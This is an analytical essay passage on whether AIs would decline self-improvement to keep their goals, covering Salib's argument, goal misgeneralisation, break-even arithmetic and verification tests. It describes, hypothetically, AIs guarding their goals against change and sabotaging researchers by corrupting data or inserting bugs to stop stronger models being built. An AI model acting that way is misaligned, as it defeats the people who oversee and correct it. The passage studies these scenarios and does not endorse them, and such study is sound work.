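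A reader of *Coalitional agency* suggested that selection may favor agents that protect one another's goals. The Persian and Roman empires, for example, let local communities keep their religions and customs, and often gave them more stability than they could have had alone. The reader expects well-organized coalitions to detect power-seekers early and destroy them, but also notes that the empires were lenient to those who surrendered. An agent that joined such a coalition might therefore keep its goal but lose the power to defend it.

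### Why an AI might decline to improve itself

Competition would threaten cautious agents less if capable AIs generally refused risky upgrades. The legal scholar Peter Salib argues in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2024) that they would. The standard reasons for people to fear a more capable AI are that it could have almost any goal, would probably seek resources and power, and is hard to align. Salib points out that an AI has the same reasons to fear an improved AI, including one it would create by modifying itself.

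Salib gives two reasons why an AI may not be able to preserve its goals by training its successor on the objective function that people used to train it. The function may reward each AI only for the paper clips that it makes itself, in which case the successor is a competitor. The original AI may also have learned to want something slightly different from what the function rewards. For example, it may have learned to value bending metal into paper clips. A more capable successor trained on the same function may discover that casting is more efficient and learn to value casting instead. Although this successor does better on the objective function, it fails by the original's own goal.

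Researchers have seen AIs learn the wrong goal in this way. One AI was rewarded for opening chests with keys in an environment where keys were always scarcer than chests. When the researchers moved it to an environment with twice as many keys as chests, it collected all the keys, although half of them were useless.

Salib then considers the order in which an AI would acquire three abilities. He thinks recognizing the danger of self-improvement is the easiest, since most people can follow the argument. Improving on the best existing AI is harder, and aligning the result is harder still, since nobody has managed it. An AI that could improve itself would therefore probably understand the risk before it could remove it, so it would wait to improve itself. If alignment turned out to be easier than self-improvement, the AI wouldn't have to wait, but people would probably solve alignment soon too.

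Salib predicts that progress will level off for a time at roughly human-level ability, at least if the AIs can prevent further upgrades. They may be unable to, because people can build stronger models without their consent. Rival AIs might also push one another into upgrading. Salib thinks AIs could avoid such a race more easily than people can, since there may be few of them at first and they might be able to inspect one another's code. They might also stop people from building stronger AIs by corrupting data or adding bugs to researchers' programs.

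Salib's argument establishes a risk, but a risk alone isn't enough to make an expected-utility maximizer refuse an upgrade. By the break-even rule, it turns down a tripling of its achievement only if its goal has less than a one-in-three chance of surviving, and a tenfold gain only if the chance is below one in ten. The argument for refusing is stronger if the AI can wait. Suppose it could solve alignment first and then upgrade safely, achieving 30 units minus whatever it loses through the delay. If its goal has a 0.9 chance of surviving an immediate upgrade, waiting is better only if the delay loses less than 3 units. If the chance is 0.3, the agent would otherwise refuse and stay at 10 units, so waiting is better as long as the delay loses less than 20. A fast-growing rival increases the loss from any delay.

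### How verification lowers the price

An AI would have less reason to refuse an upgrade if it could check whether its goal would survive. With a perfect test, it would accept only upgrades that preserved its goal.

| Chance that the goal survives | Maximizer, without the test | Hard constraint, without the test | Either agent, with the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 27 | 10 | 28 |
| 0.3 | 10 | 10 | 16 |

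At 0.9, the test is worth 1 unit to the maximizer and 18 to the agent with the hard constraint. An agent that protects its goal more strictly can gain more from better verification.

The test doesn't have to be perfect. Suppose it never rejects a safe upgrade, and the agent accepts an upgrade only if its goal has at least a 99 percent chance of surviving. If the goal's chance of surviving was 90 percent before the test, the test has to catch about 91 percent of harmful upgrades. If it was 30 percent, the test has to catch about 99.6 percent.

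Salib doubts that such tests will be available soon. An AI might try to improve itself gradually and stop just before its values changed, but Salib thinks it would probably first have to solve interpretability, the problem of working out what a neural network's parameters represent. If it noticed the change too late, it would already want to keep its new values.

*Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues by contrast that AIs able to improve themselves probably will, because greater intelligence helps with almost any aim. An AI that can't understand its own network might find a way to build a more comprehensible AI that can understand itself.

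Some upgrades may need little verification. Critics of Salib's argument point out that an AI could run faster or on more processors, or adopt a better algorithm after proving that it is safe. Salib replies that even extra speed might change an AI's priorities. A human mind running at very high speed would solve problems differently and struggle to deal with a world that seemed to stand still. An AI may not benefit from copying itself either, if each copy values only what that copy does.

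One critic adds that the simpler an AI's utility function, the more easily the AI can guarantee that its successor shares it. If that is right, agents with simple goals can safely accept upgrades that agents with complicated goals have to refuse, and so will grow faster. Competition could then make simple goals more common even if no agent's goal became simpler.
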